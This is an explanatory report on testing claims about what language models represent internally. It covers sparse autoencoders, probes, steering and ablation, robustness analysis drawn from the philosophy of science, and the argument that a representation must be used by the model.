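# Robustness and invariance tests for claims about what a language model represents

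## How concepts are found inside a language model, and what is then claimed

A result is robust when people can detect or derive it in several independent ways, and invariant when it stays the same under changes that ought not to matter. Researchers who study neural networks apply both kinds of test to claims that a language model represents some concept internally. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have reported internal signals for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, and deception.

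Training a language model produces billions of unlabelled numbers, and finding a concept among them requires another instrument, often a second, smaller network. That instrument has its own settings and random starting point, and a person or another model chooses the name for whatever turns up. A label such as "deception" may therefore describe the instrument more than the model. This problem belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's methods at length.

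### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called an activation, which is typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so an activation halfway up the stack is the token's starting vector plus whatever the earlier layers have added.

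Researchers look for concepts as directions because a single neuron, one of the individual numbers that the model computes, tends to respond to several unrelated things. A direction is a fixed vector $\phi$ with as many entries as the activation $h$, and the projection $\phi \cdot h$ (multiply entry by entry, then add up) measures how far the activation points that way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to such a direction, meaning that the projection is large when the concept is present and that adding the direction to the activation shifts the output towards the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since other studies have found representations that no single direction captures.

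The superposition hypothesis usually accompanies that assumption. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model that stores concepts along nearly perpendicular directions can therefore hold many more concepts than it has dimensions, though the concepts interfere with one another somewhat. For this reason, researchers look for concepts in sets containing many more directions than the activation has dimensions.

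### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The whole set is the dictionary. Each entry, with its direction and the rule for when it is active, is a feature. The Golden Gate Bridge example comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following version. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

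$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by that feature's activity and adds everything up, together with a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the learned numbers to make this loss small, on average over a large sample of activations:

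$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with total activity and is weighted by $\lambda$, so training drives most features to zero on most tokens. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower it by halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction, with no gain in sparsity.

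No term in this loss refers to concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of a particular hidden structure. Many features do turn out to be readable, but this is an empirical finding that the objective does not guarantee.

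Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model released in March 2024, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and their sum accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Some 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead (never active in a sample of ten million tokens), compared with about 2 per cent in the smallest. Most features also did not closely match individual neurons. In a random subset from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

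Before training such a network, a researcher has to choose several things, including the width, which is the number of features in the dictionary, and the seed, which is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the seed's effect by giving two autoencoders the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed. The seed can matter because the loss has many local optima, which are settings of the weights that no small adjustment improves, and training from a different start may end in a different one.

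The architecture mostly means the rule that determines which features count as active. Suppose the encoder's raw outputs for one token are 2.0, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5.

- ReLU keeps the first three. The L1 penalty that goes with it also pushes all activities down, including those of features that are plainly present, an effect known as shrinkage.
- TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adopts, keeps the $k$ largest outputs. With $k = 1$ only the 2.0 survives. The count is now fixed directly and the L1 penalty can go.
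- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the budget to a whole batch of tokens. If a second token's largest output is 0.5 and $k$ is still 1, the batch has two places, and both go to the first token, for its 2.0 and its 0.6. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a token's features no longer depend on its neighbours in the batch.
- JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and leaves everything above it unchanged. With thresholds of 0.5, the 2.0 and the 0.6 survive. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it on the number of active features itself, for which L1 is only a stand-in.

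The Matryoshka design changes the loss and can be combined with several of these rules. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation using only its own features, so the features in the smallest dictionaries have to be general. They do this because ordinary dictionaries tend to lose general features to narrower ones as they widen.

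### From a feature to a label

A new feature has only a serial number, so researchers name it by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. Feature 31164353 in the largest of the Claude dictionaries was named after the Golden Gate Bridge because nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues then checked the name by asking another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade roughly 1,000 activating texts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly fits the text). Texts with strong activations scored high, while those with weaker activations tended to be about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges.

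This measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The same team says that sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. A feature can be specific without being sensitive, even when the concept is as simple as a punctuation mark. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other features in the same dictionary cover the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't". The label "apostrophe" therefore describes the texts that activate the feature fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of which apostrophes will activate it.

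Researchers can improve a feature's label by testing it on cases where it might fail. One feature in the smallest Claude dictionary was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a piece of Python code, which suggests that it detects typos. Templeton and colleagues found that it was also active on the same misspelling in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the misspelling in an English sentence, so they labelled it "code error". Nobody can do this by hand for tens of thousands of features, so Paulo and Belrose used an automated pipeline that writes a description of each feature and scores it between 0 and 1 on 100 texts where the feature is active and 100 where it is not. The average score for a dictionary of about 32,000 features was 0.72, which means that many labels in ordinary use are rough.

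### Probes, steering and ablation

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept and labels examples of it, then trains a classifier to predict the label from the activation $h$. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and converts the result to a yes or no, so its weight vector $w$ is a direction for the concept. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, or something correlated with it in the examples. Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use this information, and that a sufficiently flexible probe may compute the answer itself.

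Steering means adding to the activations along a direction, or fixing their value along it, to see how the output changes. In the simplest case, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. The direction may come from a probe, from a dictionary, or from subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. With a dictionary, the researcher can also clamp a feature, which means holding its activity at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping an addition feature to five times its maximum led the model to answer 3 when asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The labels for these features came from texts on which the features are active, but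 they also correctly predicted the effect of clamping on prompts where the features are normally inactive, which counts in their favour.

Ablation goes the other way and removes a direction or feature, to see what the model can no longer do. For a direction $w$, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

To ablate a dictionary feature, researchers set its activity to zero. The dictionary's sum never matches the activation exactly, so if they feed the edited sum back into the model, they also lose the part that the dictionary failed to rebuild, and any change in behaviour could be due to that loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the unexplained remainder and changing only the feature's own contribution. An ablation with no visible effect is also inconclusive, because the model may carry the same information along a second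 route.

### One activation, two dictionaries

Why the choice of dictionary should matter is easiest to see in a case small enough to work by hand. Let an activation have only two numbers. On a comma it is (3, 4), on any other punctuation mark (5, 0), and on all other tokens (0, 0). Commas and other marks are equally common. Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B has (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). All four have length 1, and both dictionaries rebuild both activations without error:

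| Activation | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, (3, 4) | 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) | 5·(0.6, 0.8) |
| Other mark, (5, 0) | 5·(1, 0) | 3·(0.6, 0.8) + 4·(0.8, −0.6) |
| Average total activity | 6 | 6 |

The reconstruction error is zero in each column and the penalty is the same, so A and B have the same loss. Their features would still get different labels. In A, one feature is active on every punctuation mark and the other only on commas, so "punctuation" and "comma" would be natural names. In B, the first feature is strongest on commas, so its top texts would all show commas, while the second is active on every mark except commas. Someone with dictionary A would report that the model represents punctuation as such, but no feature in B would have that name.

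Sparsity does favour a third dictionary, with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With a suitable encoder, each kind of mark then activates a single feature with activity 5, and the average falls from 6 to 5. But the (1, 0) feature is now inactive on commas, a defect called absorption. Bussmann and colleagues describe a related effect for concepts that merely occur together, where a dictionary can reduce activity by learning "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

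So a preference for few active features breaks the tie, regardless of what the model does next. Suppose a later layer reads only the first of the two numbers, to determine whether the token is a punctuation mark. Then dictionary A contains the quantity the model uses, while B, the sparser dictionary, captures it only in part. If the later layer reads along (0.6, 0.8) instead, B is better supported, but the activations alone don't show which direction the layer reads.

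### Four claims

The statement that a model "represents" the Golden Gate Bridge can mean at least four things, which commit the speaker to more and more:

1. The information can be decoded: a classifier can tell from the activations whether the text concerns the bridge.
2. A feature tracks the concept: one entry in a dictionary is active on text about the bridge and inactive on other text.
3. The model uses the concept: its later computation depends on this information in ordinary operation, when nobody is intervening.
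4. The concept is one of the model's own units: the model computes with a definite set of parts, and this is one of them, whichever instrument anyone happens to use.

The claims are ordered by ambition, but a more ambitious claim does not always imply the less ambitious ones. As the punctuation example shows, a model could depend on information that no single feature in a given dictionary tracks. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish between recovering a structure, describing a feature, identifying a mechanism and being useful for a task, and they stress that success at one does not imply success at the others. A feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the proposed explanation of its mechanism is false.

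Ordinary usage blurs these distinctions. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so their definition already includes the claim of use. In this report, a feature is only a dictionary entry. Templeton and colleagues set out to show specificity and influence on behaviour. They regard their steering results as compelling evidence that the labels match how the model uses the features, but concede that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features capture the model's computations faithfully. For the bridge feature, their grading of activating texts supports only the specificity half of the tracking claim. The steering supports a causal effect at ten times the normal maximum, but does not show that the model uses the feature in ordinary operation.

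Paulo and Belrose reject only the most ambitious claim, that a dictionary lists the features the model truly uses. They regard it as a "pragmatically useful decomposition." One can accept that and still hold that the bridge feature tracks the bridge, because these claims need different evidence. A perfectly accurate probe establishes only that the information is present. If the bridge feature did not reappear when the dictionary was trained with a new seed, that would count against the claim that it is one of the model's own units, but it would not affect the probe's result.

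## The view that agreement among independent methods marks what is real

The most ambitious claim about a feature is that it is one of the model's own units, whatever method is used to find it. An obvious test is to look for the feature with other methods. A "comma" feature that appears in only one dictionary is probably a product of that dictionary, while one that many different methods find is probably in the model. Philosophers of science call this reasoning robustness analysis. They took it largely from biologists and psychologists, who also could study their objects only through instruments and models that could mislead.

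### Agreement among models

A faithful mathematical model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, so population biologists work with simplified models they know are false. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) asked how to tell whether a result came from the essentials of such a model or from its simplifications. He proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and he called a result that follows from all the models a robust theorem.

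One of Levins's robust theorems holds that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments and from another with a continuous range of environments. Both models leave out genetics, so he added a third with a single gene in two variants.

His example of a fragile theorem is just as instructive. The standard equation for population growth is

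$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K}$$

where $x$ is the size of the population, $r$ the rate at which the species can multiply, and $K$ the number that the environment can support, which varies. A higher $r$ then leads to a smaller average population. Another biologist had derived the same result from a model of many predators and prey that has no $K$ at all, so two different models agreed. But in both of them a high $r$ also makes an oversized population crash faster, which nobody had meant $r$ to do. Adding a constant rate of predation, $-px$, can reverse the result: the population now settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$. The two models had agreed because they shared a flaw.

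### Agreement among measurements

A score on a test of honesty reflects the person's honesty and also the method, such as a questionnaire or a rating by classmates. With one trait and one method, nobody can separate the two. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore proposed measuring several traits by each of several methods and setting out all the correlations in one table. Part of their first real example, which uses data on schoolchildren from 1934, looks like this:

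| | Courtesy, rated by peers | Honesty, rated by peers | Courtesy, word association | Honesty, word association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, rated by peers | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, rated by peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word association | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word association | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself. Convergent validity requires two methods to agree about the same trait, and here they barely agree, with correlations of 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. Discriminant validity requires these two correlations to exceed those between different traits measured by different methods (0.14 and 0.06) and those between different traits measured by the same method (0.74 and 0.27). The traits should also be related to one another in the same pattern under each method.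 Someone with only the peer ratings would have seen two reliable measures of two closely related virtues. A halo effect, in which classmates give children they like high marks for everything, probably explains much of the 0.74 correlation.

Low agreement can also come from measurement error. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticise the original matrix for mixing this error with real disagreement, and they replace its raw correlations with estimates that correct for it. A simple correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This raises the 0.13 for courtesy to 0.27, but it also raises the 0.74 to 0.91, so the conclusion about these measures does not change.

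Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Even high agreement between two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed is near the reliability end.

### Robustness as a criterion of reality

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt gave these practices a single description. In his procedure, investigators derive, identify or measure something in several independent ways, look for what stays the same across them, determine how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain the cases where it fails.

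Wimsatt (1994) went further than Levins in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, making robustness the general criterion for what people may treat as real. People take a table to be real, for example, because they see and feel its edges in the same place, and an illusion that deceived every sense consistently would be very rare. Wimsatt counts detecting, deriving, measuring, defining and producing a thing as ways of gaining access to it. He does not think this criterion gives certainty, but he thinks scientists have no better one.

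Ian Hacking's argument from coincidence, in his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, applies the same idea to microscopes. If two microscopes that work on different physical principles show the same structure in a cell, the structure is probably there, because it would be a remarkable coincidence for two unrelated processes to produce the same artefact. Hacking's own criterion, as Wimsatt describes it, is narrower than robustness, because it applies only to entities and requires that experimenters can manipulate them by different means. By that criterion, steering a feature would count as evidence that it is real, but reading it with a probe would not.

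Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* (2015) distinguishes agreement among models from agreement among instruments. Instruments that detect the same thing have each been in contact with it, but models that imply the same result add no new observation. Even defenders of agreement among models accept that it needs empirical support before it can show that anything exists. Eronen therefore bases the case for a thing's reality on detection, measurement and production by independent means, and he counts its role in explanations as a further means of access.

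Eronen argues that robustness gives a scientific community a reason to believe that something exists, and that this reason can vary in strength and change over time. But something can exist without being robust. In 1969 two neuroscientists, Horace Barlow and William Levick, recorded from hundreds of cells in the cat's retina and found three whose firing rose steadily with brightness. They thought it "obviously risky" to call these a distinct type. Decades later, other researchers used staining, recordings and gene knockouts to establish that the mammalian retina contains a rare class of light-sensitive cells, and Barlow and Levick's three very probably belonged to it. A feature that has been found in only one dictionary may likewise be real, even though the evidence for it is still weak.

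### What independence is worth

Wimsatt sets out the simple mathematics behind the argument from coincidence. If a conclusion depends on a chain of $m$ steps, each with a probability $p_0$ of error, the chain holds with probability $(1 - p_0)^m$, which shrinks as the chain grows. If $m$ independent methods each support the conclusion directly, the probability that all of them err is $p_0^m$, which shrinks as methods are added. With $p_0 = 0.3$ and three methods, that probability is 0.027.

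That is the chance that three tests all mislead. The chance that the conclusion is false depends also on how many candidates were real to begin with and how often real ones pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the features under study are real and the rest are artefacts, and that 80 per cent of real features but only 30 per cent of artefacts pass any given test. After $k$ independent passes,

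$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8^k}{0.2 \times 0.8^k + 0.8 \times 0.3^k}$$

| Evidence | Probability that the feature is real |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| One pass | 0.40 |
| Two independent passes | 0.64 |
| Three independent passes | 0.83 |
| Three passes, one artefact in ten having a flaw that fools every test | 0.54 |
| Three passes, tests that always pass or fail together | 0.40 |

Tests that always pass or fail together amount to one test, so the second and third passes add nothing. The row above that is closer to ordinary research. Each test still lets through 30 per cent of artefacts, but a tenth of all artefacts have a flaw that lets them pass every test, while the others pass each test independently. The result falls from 0.83 to 0.54, although examining the tests one at a time would show no difference.

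Tests are independent in the sense meant here if, among real features, passing one test does not make a feature more likely to pass another, and the same holds among artefacts. Results will still correlate across all features together, because real features pass more often. Eronen makes the same point using two thermometers that work on different principles, which ought to agree.

Agreement among independent tests also provides no evidence if artefacts pass them as often as real representations do. If both passed each test 80 per cent of the time, three independent passes would leave the probability that the representation is real at 0.20, where it started. Campbell and Fiske's demand for discriminant validity guards against a version of this problem, in which methods agree because they give high scores to everything.

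### False robustness

Wimsatt regards undetected failures of independence as the main danger in this approach, and one of his two examples is IQ testing. Designers of newer intelligence tests used agreement with older tests as a criterion for including a question. The new tests then agreed with the old ones, even when they shared no questions, and some psychologists took this as evidence that both measured intelligence. But the designers had selected the questions for that agreement, so it was no evidence that the old tests had been right.

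The second case, which Wimsatt describes, concerns group selection, in which evolution favours traits because they help whole groups to survive or multiply. By the 1970s many mathematical models implied that group selection could matter only in rare circumstances. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that it could overpower selection among individuals over a wide range of conditions. He examined twelve of the models and identified five assumptions that were widespread among them. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Each assumption was biologically unrealistic, and each on its own counted strongly against group selection. One, for instance, allowed groups to differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, although differences in reproduction matter far more to selection.

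The modellers had not copied a single source, and they did not all want the same answer, since some were sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt argues that the assumptions looked harmless to them because they shared a habit of thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals. Using separate research teams therefore does not guarantee independent tests. Using separate training runs does not guarantee them either, since two dictionaries may agree because they started from the same weights.

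### Diversity as ruling out rivals

Independence may be the wrong thing to ask for, given how hard it is to establish. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that celebrated cases of robustness never had it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The motion persisted when he tried the pollen of other plants and then inorganic matter, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Later physicists varied the liquid, the container and the lighting, and Jean Perrin cited this record as evidence that invisible molecules were striking the particles. Yet two experiments with different pollens share almost everything, including the water and the way of suspending the grains, so if one gives a misleading result, the other probably does too.

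In Schupbach's account, a further test adds diversity when it can separate the favoured explanation from a rival that earlier tests left standing. A second kind of pollen rules out the idea that the motion belongs to one plant, and powdered stone rules out a life force. To make "explains" precise he uses a measure of how well a hypothesis $h$ explains a piece of evidence $e$:

$$\mathcal{E}(e, h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \neg e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \neg e)}$$

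The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is high when $h$ makes $e$ much less surprising. Suppose that the favoured hypothesis and a rival both explain the results so far. If the favoured hypothesis strongly explains a pass on the next test, and the rival strongly explains a failure, a pass must raise the probability of the favoured hypothesis. How much it rises depends on how plausible the rival was.

For features, this account replaces "artefact" with a list of particular causes. Suppose the chance that a feature is real is 0.2, as before, and the remaining 0.8 is split equally between accidents of the seed and peculiarities of the dictionary's training text. Suppose also that real features and products of the text always return under a new seed, and accidents of the seed never do. If a feature returns under one new seed, the probability that it is real rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A hundred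 more seeds leave it at 0.33, because real features and products of the text return under all of them. Training the dictionary on different text might distinguish the two.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that this account fits experiments like those on Brownian motion but denies that it covers many cases of agreement among models. Suppose that several models of an epidemic all predict that some measure will end it. That the measure works would not by itself explain why the models predict this; the explanation must add that the models are adequate for the question, and not by luck. Suppose also that two of the models make incompatible assumptions. If an investigator thinks that at most one can be adequate, they must assign zero probability to the explanation that both are. If they think the difference is irrelevant, they must expect the models to agree whether they are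 right or wrong, so adding the second model rules nothing out. The problem remains if the investigator is undecided between these positions.

Harris compares the second position to questioning people who either all saw a murder or all missed it, and who have agreed to give the same answer. The replies after the first add no evidence. The first position is like questioning a roomful of people when exactly one of them saw the murder and nobody knows who. If they all independently name the same suspect, that is good evidence because the witness is among them, even though the explanation for their agreement cannot be that they all saw the murder. Agreement can therefore have value that Schupbach's account leaves out.

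A sparse autoencoder is both an experimental instrument, because researchers fit it to recorded activations, and a simplified model of those activations. A researcher who already thinks that the choice of activation function makes no difference learns little when a TopK dictionary agrees with a ReLU dictionary.

### Objections and replies

Doubts about agreement among models go back to a 1993 critique by the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober, who distinguished three cases. If one of several models is true and all of them imply a result, the result is true. If all the models are false, their agreement does not make the result true. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, the result remains unproven. Levins had called his models lies, which seems to put him in the second case. Orzack and Sober added that models sharing a biological assumption are not independent.

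Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that useful models are partly true. The models share a core $C$ but differ in their simplifications, $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on. If $C$ combined with each simplification implies the result $R$, and the simplifications cover all the admissible alternatives, then $C$ alone implies $R$. Biologists use observation to choose the core and again to test its predictions. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, likewise argues that robust theorems are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence for them.

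Levins's reply works, but it limits what agreement can establish. Agreement among models with different simplifications shows that the result does not depend on those simplifications, but it does not test the core assumption that the models share. Sparse autoencoders all assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If that assumption fits some concept poorly, every dictionary may describe the concept badly in the same way.

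Eronen holds that the objection does not apply to detection by several instruments, because each detection is an observation. But the philosopher Jacob Stegenga has argued that instruments often give conflicting results, and that there is no settled way to weigh one kind of evidence against another. In the illustration above, two passes and one failure leave the probability of a real feature at 0.34 if the three tests are equally good. If the failed test was instead a strict one, which only 40 per cent of real features and 5 per cent of artefacts pass, the same results give a probability of 0.53. Researchers who do not know their tests' error rates therefore cannot tell from these results whether the feature is more likely to be real or an artefact.

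Eronen takes this as a constraint on any full theory of robustness, not as a refutation. Wimsatt is more optimistic because he thinks disagreement can be useful. If two instruments are detecting the same thing, the differences between their readings must come from the instruments, and investigators can use those differences to learn how each instrument distorts. He adds that investigators can learn this only in proportion to what they already know. This is a serious limitation for dictionaries, because researchers are still working out how dictionaries distort.

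The case philosophers have argued about most is the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane that microbiologists saw in electron micrographs of bacteria and took for a new part of the cell. It appeared under several methods of preparing the sample, so it had some robustness. But its size and number varied with the method in ways that made no sense for a real structure, and by the mid-1980s researchers knew how to produce or avoid it. Nicolas Rasmussen used the episode to argue against robustness as a criterion for what is real. Wimsatt sides with Sylvia Culp, who replied that robustness had given the right answer, because evidence that mesosomes occur naturally stopped growing while independent evidence that they were an artefact of preparation accumulated.

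Robert Hudson instead concludes from this and similar cases that the important step is to identify a process that is reliable enough, and that agreement among several processes adds little by itself. He is partly right, since one well-calibrated instrument is better than five poor ones with a common fault, and Eronen allows that a single, extremely reliable method could be enough. But it is hard to find out whether a method is reliable. The psychologist Donald Campbell, whom Wimsatt quotes, observed that researchers can check a measure only against other imperfect measures. This problem is especially serious for language models, because nobody has a list of the features in a production model against which to calibrate a dictionary.

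### Six tests for a feature

Someone who accepts the robustness view can test a feature that seems to represent a concept by varying the method in at least six ways. Each variation can rule out a different rival explanation.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Rival that a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | The dictionary's random starting point | Text, activations, width, training objective | An accident of one training run |
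| Width | The number of features | Text, activations, preference for sparsity | A product of one dictionary size |
| Architecture | The rule for which features are active, or the loss | Text, activations, sums of fixed directions | A side effect of one rule or penalty |
| Probe | Labelled examples replace reconstruction as the training signal | Activations and, for a linear probe, the search for a direction | A product of the dictionary's objective |
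| Steering | The evidence comes from the model's output | The direction and its label | A direction with no influence on behaviour |
| Downstream use | The researcher looks for dependence in ordinary operation | The direction and its label | An effect that appears only under artificial strengths |

Tests that vary a dictionary's seed, width or architecture are not very independent of one another, because a researcher normally trains all the dictionaries on the same activations from the same text, and each dictionary assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. Agreement among the dictionaries is closer to reliability than to validity, in Campbell and Fiske's terms, and ten such agreements are much weaker evidence than the formula for independent passes would imply. Training some of the dictionaries on different text would remove one shared factor.

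A dictionary and a linear probe differ more, because the probe's training involves neither reconstruction nor sparsity. They still share the activations and the assumption that a concept has a direction. They may also share data, which is easy to overlook. The probe's positive examples have to come from somewhere other than the texts that most strongly activate the dictionary feature. Otherwise, the probe will tend to agree with the feature for the same reason that newer IQ tests agreed with older ones.

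Steering and tests of downstream use depend on the model's later layers, which the dictionary and the probe don't use, so they differ most from the other tests. But a steering experiment usually takes its direction from a dictionary or a probe, so it can show that the direction has an effect but doesn't independently discover it. Steering and tests of downstream use also both rely on the assumption that one can change the activation along a single direction without disturbing much else. If an edit damages the model's computation generally, both may show an effect that has nothing to do with the concept. A probe and a test of downstream use can also share labelled examples, in which case any irrelevant pattern in those examples can affect both results.

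Before counting any of these as a pass, the researcher has to decide when two methods have found the same thing. Eronen lists this among the open problems for robustness in general. It is especially serious for features because two dictionaries almost never contain identical directions, so the researcher must choose a measure of similarity and a threshold. A wider dictionary may also replace one feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting). If "comma" and "full stop" replace "punctuation", whether "punctuation" has failed the test depends on the original claim. Explaining the failures, which is Wimsatt's fourth step, matters more here than counting the passes.

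All six tests use the same label, so they can all agree even if it is wrong. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" really responds to fiction, where characters often lie. It could still appear with every seed and width, match a probe whose examples of deception come from stories, and make the model write about liars when steered. The remedy, which Campbell and Fiske proposed for courtesy and honesty, is to run the same methods on a neighbouring concept, in this case using examples of fiction without deceit and deceit outside fiction. The results for the same concept should agree across methods more closely than the results for different concepts agree with each other.

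## The view that a representation must be used

Under the robustness view, use by the model is one kind of evidence among several, so someone could conclude from agreement among seeds, dictionaries and probes that a feature is real before anyone had shown that the model uses it. A rival view holds that a state inside a model represents a concept only if the rest of the model uses the information the state carries about that concept. Under this view, detecting the state in more ways can't replace evidence that the model uses that information.

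### Why decoding is not enough

An activation might contain two numbers that are both 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, while the next layer uses only the first number to choose between "is" and "are". A probe that uses only the second number will be right every time, even with a new seed, a different design or a fresh set of sentences, because the correlation is real. Yet setting the second number to zero would not change the verb. People usually say that a model represents something because they want to explain what the model does, and a state with no effects can't help explain that, even if many methods detect it.

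Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on patterns of brain activity. Much of this work rests on the inference that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern, this is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the "decoder's dictum". They argue that it is false and that decodability is a poor guide to what the brain represents.

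A classifier may, for instance, succeed by translating between two representational schemes. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Binary notation writes six as 110, with columns for fours, twos and ones where decimal has hundreds, tens and ones. But every decimal numeral corresponds to exactly one binary numeral, so a decoder can learn the mapping. The simulated system used binary, so it would be wrong to conclude from the decoder's success that the system works in decimal.

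Information is also too common to be the whole of representation. Smoke carries information about fire, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) links the philosophical tradition that starts from such examples to the use of probes on language models. The usual measure is mutual information:

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about a property $Z$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation $h$ is known. The measure is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, though we would not say that fire represents smoke.

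### From information to use

Researchers in different fields require different things of a representation beyond carrying information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the resulting concepts of representation into three levels.

| Level | A state represents something if | Typical evidence | What remains open |
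|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on that thing | A correlation | What counts as an error, and which of several correlated things the state represents |
| 2. Usable | Its information bears on the system's goals, or has a format the system could read, or both | A simple decoder succeeds | Whether anything in the system reads it |
| 3. Used | It affects later processing or behaviour | An intervention changes what the system does | The exact content and format |

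Useful information isn't always in an easily readable format. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which is useful, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Conversely, a rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format, although texture doesn't help the rat find its way. Even a state that carries useful, easily readable information may have no effect on what the animal does.

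Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels by merit. If someone memorises a foreign phrase without understanding it, the resulting state does almost nothing until they learn the language, and level 3 excludes it. Engineers who want to control a robotic arm from brain signals need readable information, whether or not the brain already uses it. Similarly, a probe that reliably detected deception from a signal the model does not use would be a useful alarm, although it could not explain why the model deceives. The argument for requiring use therefore applies when the goal is to explain what the model does.

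None of the levels requires a state to be one of the model's own units. For example, a direction that mixes several units could meet level 3 by affecting behaviour.

### Deception, or stories about deception?

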